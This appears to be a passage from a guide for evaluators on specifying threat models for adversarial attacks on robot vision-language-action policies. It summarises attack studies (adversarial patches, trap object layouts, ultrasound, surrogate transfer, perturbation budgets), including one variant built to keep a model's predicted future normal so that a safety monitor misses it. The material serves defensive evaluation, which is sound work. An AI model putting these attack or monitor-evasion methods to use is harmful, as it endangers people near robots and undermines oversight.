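| Laser blinding | 78.0% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected light | 97.8% | 1 of 10 |
| Interference that cuts and rejoins the image | 94.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Interference that adds colour stripes | 99.0% | 6 of 10 |
| Laser that adds colour stripes | 96.0% | 3 of 10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 83.4% | 1 of 10 |

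The simulated figures are for the LIBERO tasks that vary which objects are present. Lu and colleagues report strong agreement between simulation and reality, but for π0 the physical attacks did far more damage than the simulated ones. Projected light made almost no difference in the simulator and caused nine failures in ten trials on the real arm. The comparison is imperfect because the real arm had a different task, picking up and placing blocks, and its policy was trained on only an hour of demonstrations. Ten trials is also a small sample, and a policy with a true success rate of 30% could still fail all ten. Even so, an evaluator who relied on the simulation would have judged π0 fairly safe from most of these attacks.

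The microphone attacks show why a threat model should list every sensor the attacker can reach. The robot in the study took spoken instructions. When ultrasound drowned them out, π0's success rate in simulation fell from 95.8% to 4.6% on tasks that share a scene and differ only in the goal. It fell to 27.2% on tasks with varied objects. A policy can sometimes guess the task from the scene, but not when the same scene is used for several tasks. *BadWAM* rules out changes to the instruction, so its results do not apply to an attacker with an ultrasonic speaker.

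### An object added to the scene

An attacker who cannot tamper with the robot or its data may still be able to place an object in the robot's workspace. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, the attacker may place a textured sphere with a 3 cm radius there, but cannot change the instruction, the robot's joint readings or the policy.

The average drops of 31.2 to 39.9 are in percentage points, so they don't show what share of its successes a policy lost. Across 13 simulated tasks on a clear table, π0's success rate fell from 76.7% to 36.8%, a drop of 39.9 points and a loss of about half its successes. On harder versions with random lighting and clutter, it fell from 35.7% to 1.8%, a smaller drop of 33.8 points but a loss of nearly all its successes. The second policy tested, RDT, showed a similar pattern.

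The experimenters also printed the sphere and tested it on a real two-armed Aloha robot. Average success over five tasks fell from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT and from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0. These drops of 25.6 and 31.8 points are about four-fifths as large as those in simulation on the same tasks.

A visitor could carry the ball in a pocket and leave it on a table, but preparing it was harder. Although the attackers needed no access to the policies' internals, they had to run the policies many times in a simulator, and the optimisation took roughly a week on a high-end graphics processor.

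The study reports no trials with a plain ball, so it does not directly show how much of the damage came from the texture. The ball's mere presence probably accounts for a minor part of the full effect, though the evidence is indirect. When the experimenters optimised the texture only to make the arm's movements shaky, success fell by just 7.7 to 11.6 points. An evaluator should still run the plain-ball trials, because if an ordinary ball caused most of the damage, the attacker could skip the week of computing.

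A threat model in which the attacker "can add an object" also needs to specify where. In *DRIFT* (2026), the attacker places a sticker 2 to 3 cm across over the robot's gripper, where it covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image and leaves the rest unchanged. The sticker is smaller and less conspicuous than the sphere, but the attacker has to touch the arm to place it, which a visitor behind a safety fence cannot do.

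### Objects merely rearranged

*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker further. Before the robot starts work, the attacker may look at the scene and then move objects already in it. The attacker may not add objects, change the instruction, tamper with the cameras, or read or modify the policy.

One task is to clear a desk. In the safe layout, the robot can remove an object safely. In the trap layout, the same object is holding up something heavy, which falls when the robot removes the object. The image is still accurate and the robot still does what it was told to do, but the consequence is different.

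Any change of layout might confuse a policy, so the experiment included a control layout in which the heavy object stands beside the support at the same distance. This layout looks just as unusual but is harmless. Seven models, including OpenVLA and π0, triggered the hazard in 78.6% to 92.9% of trap scenes and in at most 1.4% of control scenes. Over 80% of the individual actions were identical in the safe and trap layouts. The control makes this better evidence than the sphere study because it rules out the explanation that the robots coped badly with unfamiliar scenes.

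The high rates show how often a policy goes ahead with its usual action when that action is dangerous, because the researchers discarded any trap that the robot's usual action did not set off. The rates do not mean that four out of five random rearrangements would cause an accident, so an attacker would still have to find a layout that works. That probably isn't hard, since people who looked at 30 of the scenes could tell the dangerous ones from the harmless ones with 95.7% accuracy.

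Liu, Lei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA and π0 on physical robots, with 60 trials per model in each condition. The hazards again occurred often in trap layouts and almost never in control layouts.

People can also create such a trap by accident, for example by stacking a heavy box on a light one. A robot's owner would therefore want to fix this weakness even if there were no attackers.

### Would this attacker need to alter images at all?

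Once an evaluator has chosen an entry point, it helps to check whether an attacker with that access would bother to alter images or could cause the same harm more directly.

The Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, shows why it matters where an attacker can intervene. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took one apart, copied its software and monitored its network traffic. The robot runs 22 services, including one that controls its movements and others that install updates and stream video. Camera images, sound and joint data travel through the same internal messaging system. The paper lists unverified updates as a weakness that could let an attacker plant malicious software. A companion paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), reports that a flaw in the robot's Bluetooth set-up procedure gives an attacker full administrator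 access.

An intruder with that much control could presumably stop the movement service or send it false commands, which would be easier than making the robot fall over by changing each pixel value by at most 8. The two studies support this conclusion only indirectly, because they demonstrated surveillance and preparations for attacks on other computers, not dangerous movements. The G1's design does not seem unusually careless. Mayoral-Vilches gives its security a B+ and considers its protections more elaborate than those of other commercial robots. *Not an Accident* (2026) cites further authentication flaws in the Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and internal messaging of commercial humanoids.

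The same problem arises when the attacker has access only to the network. In the system that Nagaraja and colleagues analyse, the robot receives movement commands and sends back sensor data over the same wireless link. An attacker who can modify that traffic could alter the commands or replay an old command that is no longer safe. A threat model that lets this attacker change images but not commands must include a reason for that restriction.

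An attacker might tamper with a robot's camera images instead of sending it false commands for several reasons. The robot may reject commands without a valid digital signature but accept unsigned images from a cheap wall camera. A device on the camera cable can reach only images. An attacker may also prefer a failure that looks like an ordinary mistake by the policy, since false commands could leave traces in a log. The evaluator should state in the threat model which reason applies, because the owner may be able to remove the entry point by addressing it. For example, signing the wall camera's video might cost less than training a more robust policy.

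A digital attack model can still be useful when no realistic attacker has exactly this access, because it can yield a worst-case bound that covers weaker attackers. Giving the attacker more freedom never raises V, so a success rate guaranteed against the digital attacker also holds against any visitor who can do nothing the digital attacker can't. *CertVLA* (2026) takes this approach. Its attacker may put any pixels into one connected region of an image, provided the region fits inside a square of fixed size. The certificate does not depend on how the pixels got there, so it covers a sticker, a poster or a phone screen, as long as the object stays within the permitted area in each protected camera view.

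A digital attacker, who changes only the image, cannot physically block the arm or alter how objects respond to it. A physical attacker can do both, for example by placing a sphere on the table in the arm's way or by rearranging a stack of boxes, which changes what happens when the robot lifts one. Even if the robot is guaranteed to act as it would have on the clean image, that action can still bring the rearranged stack down.

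The reply also applies only to guarantees, because a successful digital attack does not show that a visitor could do the same.

### Three attackers and one warehouse arm

Suppose a warehouse uses a robot arm to move goods from a shelf into boxes. An overhead camera sends video over the building's network to a server that runs the policy, and a wrist camera connects to the same server by its own cable. The server signs its movement commands, and the arm rejects any without a valid signature. The policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model whose weights anyone can download. When nobody interferes, the arm completes 97% of its tasks.

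The owner is worried about a visitor on a guided tour, an intruder on the building's network, and a person far away who has downloaded the weights.

| | Visitor | Network intruder | Weights downloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry point** | Objects on the shelf | Overhead camera's video | None |
| **Can do** | Leave an object or move the goods | Read and replace overhead images | Study the policy and prepare image changes |
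| **Cannot do** | Touch the arm, its data or its instructions | Change wrist images, commands or real objects | Change anything in the warehouse |
| **Needs to alter images?** | No, moving goods may be enough | Yes, because the arm rejects false commands | Has no way to do so |
| **What to test** | Rearranged goods, a plain object, a textured object | Altered overhead images with true wrist images | Nothing alone; test with a partner who has access |

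The evaluator should test the visitor's easiest attacks first. If moving a heavy box onto a light one already causes accidents, work on adversarial textures won't solve the owner's problem. The evaluator should also check how close the tour gets to the shelf. A visitor who can reach the gripper could attach a sticker, and one with a laser could dazzle the overhead camera from a distance. Both attacks would need additional columns because they require different access and equipment.

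The network intruder's column depends on commands being signed, a protection that is often missing in practice. ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, offers authentication and encryption, but according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), teams often leave them out because they are hard to configure. Even with both features on, an intruder can learn which data streams exist from the way the robot's programs find one another. If the warehouse had not used signatures, the intruder could send commands to the arm, and a test with altered images would miss the main danger.

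The unaltered wrist images also matter, because a test that alters the images from both cameras assumes a stronger intruder than this one and could make the arm look more vulnerable than it is. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, the textured sphere cut success by more than 30 points when it was visible to all three cameras, but by only 14.3 to 18.6 points when it was visible to one. That was a different kind of attack, but it suggests that the number of cameras an attacker reaches can greatly change the result.

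Someone who has only the weights ranks high on knowledge and at zero on disruption. The set G contains nothing that affects the robot, so V(G) is 97%, the undisturbed success rate. Research on white-box attacks can obscure this point. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), the attacker knows the policy's parameters and uses them to compute an image change that makes the robot perform a different task. But the threat model also assumes that the change, either a faint pattern across the whole image or a local patch, appears every time the policy reads an image, and downloading the weights doesn't give an attacker the ability to do that.

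The downloader becomes dangerous by working with someone who has access. A visitor who receives a printed pattern computed from the weights gains an option, so V for the pair is no higher than V for the visitor alone, and may be much lower. Since the weights are public, the evaluator should probably assume that the visitor and the intruder have them too, and read the third column as describing what they know.

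For the network intruder, the finished entry could read: "The attacker can replace any image from the overhead camera before it reaches the policy. The attacker cannot change the wrist camera's images, the joint readings, the instruction, the policy, the movement commands or any physical object. We assume the attacker alters images because the arm rejects unsigned commands." A security engineer at the warehouse could check each sentence without knowing about adversarial examples.

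## Stating what the attacker knows and can observe

The entry for the warehouse's network intruder lists what the intruder can change, but not what they know about the policy or what they can see while the arm is working. Both affect how much damage the intruder can do. Most papers cover both with a single term: white-box, black-box, or grey-box for an attacker who knows part of the model's internals. These terms describe only the attacker's knowledge of the model, so two studies that call their attacker black-box can differ widely in what else they assume.

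### Four kinds of knowledge

An evaluator can describe the attacker more precisely by considering four things separately:

- **The model's internals** are its architecture and weights. Someone who has them can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to push the robot's actions in a chosen direction.
- **The model's outputs** are whatever the attacker gets back after a query, that is, after submitting an input of their own choice.
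- **The present episode** is what the attacker sees while the robot works, such as camera images, the arm's movements or the instruction.
- **Example data** includes recordings of this robot or similar ones, and simulators of the same task.

An attacker may know the policy, know the deployment site, or be able to query the policy, and may have only some of these capabilities. A person who has downloaded the weights may never have seen the warehouse where the robot works, and a cleaner who watches the arm every evening may know nothing about neural networks. The cleaner also can't query the policy, because they see only how the arm responds to situations that happen to arise.

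Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, write an attacker's knowledge of a classifier as

θ = (D, X, f, w)

where D is the training data, X the features that the model uses, f the learning algorithm and w the trained weights. A white-box attacker knows all four. A typical grey-box attacker knows X and f but has to collect similar data and train a substitute model. Even a "zero-knowledge" attacker has a rough idea of the first two, since anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it takes in pixels and learned from pictures of animals. Anyone attacking the warehouse arm likewise knows that it has cameras and puts goods into boxes, so "the attacker knows nothing" is almost never an accurate entry. The formula has no term for the present episode because a classifier labels one input at a time. Teixeira and colleagues' disclosure resources,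 the data an attacker can read during the attack, fill that gap.

Attackers also differ in how much of a model's output they can see. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) sorts 164 attacks on image classifiers partly by whether a query returns only a label, the scores of the top few labels or the scores of all labels. It also describes an attacker who runs an encrypted model on their own hardware and can query it without limit but can't read its weights. Someone who buys a second copy of a robot may be in that position.

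*AdvNav* (2026) studies robots that follow directions through buildings. Its "black-box" attacker receives scores for every valid action and the final measures of how well the robot navigated, while a passer-by would see only the turn the robot took. The black-box attacker in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has less access, submitting images and instructions and getting back only the predicted actions.

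Han and colleagues also tested how much the attacker loses without access to the model's internals. They designed natural-looking patches (patterns confined to a small area of the image) and measured attack success against OpenVLA on LIBERO. Success was 100% with gradients and 86.0% with predicted actions alone. The same measure was 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary one, so the attack kept most of its effect without gradients. An older method fell from 99.8% with gradients to 42.3% when Han and colleagues adapted it to use only predicted actions, barely above the result for an ordinary patch. The value of internals therefore depends heavily on how well the attacker can search without them.

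Suya and colleagues found a related problem with classifiers. Their new attack used the score of the top label but did worse than an existing attack that used only the label. Extra information can't make an attacker's task harder, so the existing attack was a better search method. An evaluator therefore shouldn't rank kinds of knowledge by comparing success rates from attacks that use different methods.

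### When to assume white-box access

White-box access is a realistic assumption when the robot runs published weights. *How vulnerable is my policy?* (Patil, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) justifies its white-box attacker this way, and other researchers had released several of the policies it attacks.

Assuming a white-box attacker is sensible for a defender who wants to know the worst case, since a guarantee against a white-box attacker also covers a black-box one. White-box tests can still underestimate the damage, because a poor white-box search can miss damage that a good black-box search would find. Biggio and Roli's description of these tests as giving an empirical upper bound on the damage is therefore a little too strong.

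Assuming white-box access overstates the threat when the attacker has only a model related to the deployed policy. *TRAP* (2026) points out that training a VLA from scratch is expensive, so companies often fine-tune a public model on their own tasks instead. An attacker can prepare a patch on the public model and try it on the private one. In the study's tests, attack success fell from 48.05% to 18.39% when a patch was transferred between two versions of MolmoAct, and from 33.10% to 9.20% between two versions of InstructVLA. The MolmoAct test went from a fine-tuned version to the original, the opposite of what this attacker would do, so it is only a rough guide to the risk for a private model.

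The term "white-box" also doesn't specify what the attacker sees during the episode. Patil and colleagues tested one attacker who computes a new change for every image and another who must prepare a single change in advance and use it throughout. Both know all the weights, but only the first needs to see the camera images live.

### Seeing only the start of an episode

Researchers have often assumed that an attacker can study the whole episode before designing a patch against a VLA. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) instead let the attacker see only the first K camera frames, along with the arm's states and actions. The attacker must then choose one patch that stays in place for the rest of the episode.

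The attack places the patch using the model's attention maps, which show how strongly the model links each part of the image to the words of the instruction. It then optimises the patch's pattern to shift attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to make the arm move in sharp curves. Both effects make task failure more likely, though neither is itself a task failure.

Wang and colleagues tested four OpenVLA models, each trained on one group of LIBERO tasks, over 1,000 episodes per group. They also ran three methods from the first study of patches on VLAs, using the same K frames and number of optimisation rounds. The table shows the share of episodes that failed under the new attack, with figures for UADA, one of the earlier methods, in brackets.

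| Tasks | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 30 | K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 83.2% (32.6%) | 86.4% (35.9%) | 90.7% (63.8%) | 89.7% (61.9%) |
| Long | 71.0% (12.0%) | 73.8% (47.5%) | 86.6% (54.7%) | 89.1% (58.5%) |
| Goal | 47.0% (28.6%) | 60.2% (32.4%) | 72.8% (59.5%) | 71.7% (59.4%) |
| Spatial | 33.4% (21.1%) | 70.4% (53.6%) | 73.8% (57.4%) | 72.4% (46.1%) |

On the Object tasks, where an episode lasts up to 280 steps, ten frames were nearly as useful to the attacker as forty. On the Spatial tasks ten frames were not enough, and another of the earlier methods did slightly better, at 35.2%. Wang and colleagues think the short, tightly constrained movements in these tasks give the policy a chance to correct small errors.

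In three of the four groups, failures fell slightly between K = 30 and K = 40. The attacker with K = 40 has to wait for all forty frames, so it has less of the episode left to disrupt. The drop is consistent with the rule that more freedom for the attacker never raises V, because this attacker cannot choose to act after thirty frames, as one allowed to watch for *up to* forty could.

The table has no column for an undisturbed policy or an ordinary patch, which makes the lower figures hard to interpret. In Han and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed 38.0% of Object episodes with an ordinary patch in view, so UADA, at 32.6% with K = 10, may be no more effective than an ordinary patch. The 12.0% for the Long tasks is harder to explain, because OpenVLA failed 46.3% of Long episodes in Han and colleagues' tests with no patch at all. The two studies probably selected or counted episodes differently,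 so comparisons between them are rough.

The attack also worked on Hume, a VLA with a different architecture. Depending on the task group, Hume failed in 52.2% to 69.0% of episodes at K = 10 and in 82.2% to 86.3% at K = 30. Wang and colleagues also ran a test on a real arm running OpenVLA, with a printed patch 18 cm square on a stand facing the overhead camera. Success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another fell from 58% to 8%. With 50 trials per condition, chance can't explain such large drops. But the baseline scene had no patch, so some of the failures might have occurred with any printed card in view.

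Timing would be a problem for a real attacker. In the simulator, the patch can appear right after the last observed frame. But computing it took about 50 seconds on a high-end processor at K = 30, and a physical attacker would then have to print it. The robot might well have finished by then. It would be more practical to watch one episode and put the patch in place for later ones, though this attack differs slightly from the simulated one.

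This attacker sees little of the episode but needs to know a lot about the model. They can query it and use its attention maps and gradients. Wang and colleagues call this "partial-access gray-box" and exclude fully black-box policies in their stated limitations. The attacker also gets the policy's camera frames and exact readings of the arm's state. A warehouse visitor who films the arm on a phone has neither, though they could download the weights and perhaps estimate the frames and arm state from the video.

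### Working from recordings alone

In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied almost the opposite attacker, who reads every observation the controller receives but has no access to its internals and never submits trial inputs to it. The attacker's only information about the controller comes from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour. The controllers had learned by reinforcement learning under a safety limit, such as a maximum speed.

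The attacker uses the recordings to build three models:

- A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the action.
- A surrogate policy stands in for the controller that the attacker can't inspect.
- A scoring model estimates how far a situation departs from those in the safe recordings.

At each step, the attacker reads the true observation and uses these models to search for a small change to it that should lead the robot into an unsafe state. The real controller then receives the altered observation.

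In CarRun, a simulated driving task, the controller broke its safety limits on an average of 0.1 steps per episode without an attack and on about 257 of 300 steps under the largest perturbation. The attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and perturbation size. In 7 of them, it also beat two attacks that had access to the controller's estimates of future reward and cost.

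The recordings need not come from the target. When Fan and colleagues used recordings of a different controller doing the same task, the damage was about the same (median ratio 1.03). Keeping a robot's own logs secret may therefore help little if similar recordings are public, as LIBERO's demonstrations are.

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of 5 under random noise of the same size and none of 20 without interference. When the attacker had the real controller's gradients, the robot left the track in all 5 runs.

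However, "demonstrations only" understates what this attacker needs. Training the surrogate policy also requires a simulator or other environment that matches the task, and the attacker has to read and alter the observations at every step. The study's table of information requirements includes gradients, queries, recordings and several other items, but not live observations. In the warehouse, the network intruder might have some of this access, but the visitor wouldn't.

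The attack has also not been shown to work on camera images. On the wheeled robot, software first compressed each image into 128 numbers, and the attacker altered those numbers and two motion readings, not the pixels. Fan and colleagues leave attacks on visual inputs and VLAs to future work.

### Preparing an attack on another model

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can prepare a change on a surrogate model that they do have, then try it on the target. The attacker then has complete knowledge of the surrogate's internals, but not of the target's.

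Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, give a mathematical reason why this can work. Suppose each model turns an image x into a list of features, and the target's features are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's:

f_target(x) = f_surrogate(x) A + e(x)

The matrix A converts one model's features into the other's, and e(x) is the part that A misses. Let Δ_s and Δ_t be the changes that a patch causes in the surrogate's and the target's features, and suppose that it changes e(x) by at most r. Then

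‖Δ_t‖ ≥ σ ‖Δ_s‖ − r

where σ is the smallest factor by which A can shrink a change. If σ is 0.5 and r is 2, a patch that shifts the surrogate's features by 10 must shift the target's by at least 3. If σ is close to zero, the bound guarantees nothing. In their measurements, a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features, so the models have much in common but also differ considerably. And a shift in features doesn't always make the robot fail.

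Patches prepared on OpenVLA, the surrogate model, were tested on OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of it. One OpenVLA-OFT model, trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, fell from 98.25% success to 5.75% with a patch prepared on simulated data, and to 40.25% with one prepared on real-world data. Four versions trained on one group each did better, averaging 43.5% success with the simulated-data patch and 61.5% with the real-world one. Because all these models are closely related to OpenVLA, the results are weak evidence of how a patch would do against an unrelated model.

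Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, tested more distant targets. They noticed that patches optimised to disrupt a robot's actions often come to look like robot arms, and designed a patch to make the policy mistake it for its own arm. They prepared it on one OpenVLA model and tried it on 11 others. Averaging their results within each family of models gives these failure rates:

| Target models | No patch | Random noise | Picture of an arm | Prepared patch |
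|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other OpenVLA models (3) | 28.7% | 33.5% | 44.7% | 99.9% |
| UniVLA (4) | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.3% | 73.6% |
| CronusVLA (4) | 8.3% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 21.1% |

The overall average of 61.64% is not typical of any of these families. Results also varied within a family. UniVLA failed 100% of the Object tasks but only 25.2% of the Goal tasks. A patch prepared on real-world images instead had a similar average of 63.68% and was also weak against CronusVLA.

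An attacker needs hardly any knowledge to paste in a picture of an arm, yet doing so raised the failure rate of OpenVLA, the surrogate model, from 16.0% to 66.2%. An evaluator should try an attack this simple before concluding that an attacker needs a surrogate.

The surrogate doesn't have to be a robot policy. VLA developers usually start from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and many of these are public. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) prepared patches on Prismatic-7B, the model from which OpenVLA was built. Across three methods, these patches cut OpenVLA's average success from 68.75% to between 33.2% and 41.4%. Patches prepared on LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's language model but not its image encoder, cut it to between 43.8% and 44.9%. Patches prepared on PaliGemma, which shares neither, did little better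 than a random patch. The study concludes that sharing the language model alone is not enough for strong transfer. The figures support this, although for one method the gap between Prismatic and LLaVA was only about 3.5 percentage points.

Among smaller policies without a language model, whether an attack transfers seems to depend as much on the task as on the architecture. Patil and colleagues prepared one fixed change against each of five imitation-learning methods. In a cube-lifting task, Diffusion Policy failed every time under the change prepared against it but succeeded every time under the other four. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into place, changes often transferred between the other methods. One prepared against the simplest policy reduced a different policy's score to 0.08, about as low as the 0.09 from the change prepared against that policy itself. A failed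 transfer is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since a different surrogate or task might change the result.

### What "model-agnostic" leaves out

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents a patch attack called EDPA. The attacker needs the parameters of the VLA's image encoder, but no knowledge of the robot arm or of the large language model inside the VLA. EDPA uses the encoder to find a patch that changes how the scene is represented and how well that representation matches the instruction.

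"Model-agnostic" here means that the same procedure works on different models, not that one patch works on all of them. Xu and colleagues made separate patches for OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0. OpenVLA failed 100% of episodes, compared with 46.7% under random patches. OpenVLA-OFT failed 64.8%, compared with 14.3%, and π0 failed 46.1%, compared with 19.4%. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 use two cameras, and the attack placed a separate patch in each camera's image, which a visitor with one sticker couldn't easily reproduce.

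An attack that needs only the encoder requires the attacker to know less, because many developers build on public encoders. But if the developer has retrained the encoder along with the rest of the policy, the public copy is only a surrogate, and the attacker must rely on the attack transferring to the retrained version.

### Questions for the knowledge entry

An evaluator can turn the four kinds of knowledge into questions that the robot's owner should be able to answer:

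1. **Which weights does the attacker have?** They may have the exact deployed weights, an earlier public version, only the image encoder, or an unrelated model. If the owner has fine-tuned the policy privately, the evaluator should test an attack prepared on the public version as well as a white-box attack.
2. **Can the attacker submit inputs, and what comes back?** The answer should cover copies of the robot as well as the robot itself, and distinguish actions from scores. The number of queries belongs in the perturbation budget.
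3. **What can the attacker see during the episode, and how soon can they use it?** Seeing the policy's own camera images differs from watching the arm across a room. The entry should also state whether the attacker knows the instruction.
4. **What recordings or simulators can the attacker get?** Recordings of another robot doing the same task may be good enough.

It isn't always obvious what an attacker can observe. The warehouse server signs its movement commands, which stops the intruder from forging them but not from reading them. If the server doesn't also encrypt them, the intruder can query the live policy by replacing an overhead image and reading the command that follows. Each query also moves the arm, however, which might attract attention.

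For this intruder, the entry could read: "The attacker has the policy's exact weights, because they are public and we use them unchanged. During an episode the attacker can read every overhead image and every movement command, but not the wrist images, the joint readings or the instruction. The attacker can record what they read and download public demonstrations of similar tasks." If the owner later fine-tunes the policy on the warehouse's own goods and keeps the new weights private, the first sentence will no longer be true. A white-box test would then represent a stronger attacker than this intruder, and the evaluator should report it as a worst case.

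## Setting the perturbation budget

The perturbation budget limits the number of queries, the size of the change to each pixel value, the area that may change, the number of images the attacker may alter and the computing time. Each limit can change the result, so the evaluator should justify each one.

### Converting ε to a common unit

Values of ε on different pixel scales need a common unit, and the easiest is the grey level, which is one step on the 0–255 scale. To convert, multiply ε by 255 and divide by the width of the scale. The images in *BadWAM* run from −1 to 1, a width of 2, so its limit is

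0.06 × 255 / 2 = 0.06 × 127.5 = 7.65 grey levels

So "0.06" in one paper and "8/255" in another may mean almost the same limit or very different ones:

| Reported ε | Pixel scale | Grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | −1 to 1 | 7.65 |
| 0.06 | 0 to 1 | 15.3 |
| 8/255 | 0 to 1 | 8 |
| 8/255 | −1 to 1 | 4 |

Some image encoders use a third scale, subtracting an average from each colour and dividing by that colour's standard deviation. A common standard deviation for red is 0.229 on the 0–1 scale. With that value, an ε of 0.06 allows red to change by only 3.5 grey levels.

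The threat model should also specify where in the software the limit applies. The attacker in *BadWAM* changes the images after the robot's software has shrunk each camera view to 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker who replaces the original video has a harder job, because shrinking an image can blur fine patterns. Ordinary video also stores only whole grey levels, so a limit of 7.65 levels allows a change of at most 7.

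### One limit, several outcomes

*BadWAM* tested three versions of Fast-WAM. The first outputs only actions, the second generates the future and the actions together, and the third generates the future and then computes the actions. The attack altered the image at every replanning step, always with ε = 0.06. Each success rate comes from 800 LIBERO episodes, 20 for each of 40 tasks.

| Version | Undisturbed | Random noise | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
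|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 96.5% | – | 43.1% | – |
| Future and actions together | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Future first | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 52.8% |

For the version that generates the future and the actions together, the success rate at the same ε is 71.0%, 61.5% or 49.2%, depending on what the attacker knows and does. Adding random noise requires no knowledge of the policy, yet it caused nearly three-quarters of the black-box attack's drop in success on the two versions tested with noise. The attack's search added only 9.5 and 9.1 percentage points to the drop, although Li and colleagues describe noise as much weaker than their attack.

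Other policies are far less sensitive to noise. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) added uniform random noise of up to 8/255 to OpenVLA's images, and the failure rate rose only from 23.5% to 23.9%. An evaluator therefore has to run the noise control on the policy being tested and can't rely on the result from another study.

The white-box attacker in *BadWAM* did more damage than the black-box attacker with much less computation. It computed one image change at the start of the episode, in 16 gradient steps. The black-box attacker made 17 queries at every replanning step, or 510 in an episode with 30 such steps. The white-box result isn't a true upper bound on the attack's strength, although Li and colleagues use it as one. An attacker with gradients who recomputed the change at each replanning step would have more freedom, and more freedom never raises V.

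The attack's effect also depends on the tasks. On RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, the black-box attack with the same ε and number of queries cut success by only 7.7, 7.3 and 17.5 points. The version that generates the future first lost the most, though it had lost the least on LIBERO.

### Choosing a value for ε

Li and colleagues chose a limit that keeps the altered image visually close to the original. If no person or program compares the two images, the evaluator can't justify any single limit and should report results for several.

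*BadWAM* sweeps the perturbation budget ε using a variant of the attack that is also designed to keep the model's predicted future looking normal, so that a safety monitor won't notice. At ε = 0.01, or 1.3 grey levels, the two model versions that predict the future still completed 97.3% and 96.9% of episodes. At 0.06 they completed 63.0% and 67.0%, and at 0.20, or 25.5 grey levels, they completed none. The sweep has no random-noise control, so it's unclear how much of the damage at 0.20 would also have occurred with random noise of the same size.

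A sweep over ε can mislead if something else changes along with ε. Zhang, Tao and colleagues attacked OpenVLA's image encoder and found average failure rates of 39.2% at 2/255, 90.7% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255. But they allowed two search steps at 2/255, four at 4/255 and eight at 8/255. When they kept ε at 4/255 and raised the number of steps from four to six, the failure rate rose from 90.7% to 100%. Part of the increase across the sweep may therefore come from the longer search, and a longer search at 2/255 may cause more failures than the 39.2% they measured.

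Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, avoided this problem by giving the attacker 40 gradient steps per replanning step at every value of ε. They attacked π0.5, a successor to π0 that also turns random numbers into movements step by step. Their simpler white-box attack is designed to shift only the final actions, while their new one is also designed to disturb each step leading to them. The table shows how many percentage points each attack cut from task success, with the simpler attack's figures in brackets.

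| ε | Main task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 98 (98) | – | – |
| 2/255 | 91 (87) | 35 (22) | 47 (43) |
| 1/255 | 38 (17) | 2 (0) | 5 (0) |

At 3/255, both attacks make the robot fail nearly every time, so the difference in their strength shows only at smaller limits. At 1/255, a change of one grey level, the new attack lowered the success rate by 38 points on the main task but barely changed it on the other two. The smallest ε that breaks π0.5 therefore varies by task, even within one group of LIBERO tasks.

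These figures are rough, since each comes from only eight or nine random seeds with three trials per seed. Random noise at 3/255 caused no failures on the main task. But the length of the search mattered a great deal. In earlier trials with larger limits, the new attack removed only about 7 points when it had 3 gradient steps instead of 40.

Pan and colleagues set a second limit of 0.02 on the root-mean-square change, on the 0–1 scale. This limit has no effect, because the root-mean-square change can never exceed the largest change, which is already capped at 3/255, or about 0.012. An evaluator should check that each limit in a budget rules out perturbations that the other limits allow.

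### Area, objects and words

An attacker may need to change only a small part of an image. OpenVLA's encoder divides each image into 256 squares. When Zhang, Tao and colleagues perturbed only the 10% of squares that the encoder weighted most heavily, OpenVLA failed 91.4% of episodes at 4/255, about the same as when they perturbed the whole image. Limiting the attacker to 10% of the image would therefore have given OpenVLA almost no protection against this attack.

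The limit should also specify whether the altered area must be in one piece. An intruder inside the computer can easily alter about 25 squares scattered over the image and change their positions from one image to the next, but nobody could reproduce this with a sticker. For a sticker or poster, it makes more sense to state the size in centimetres and the distance from the camera, and calculate the share of the image from those.

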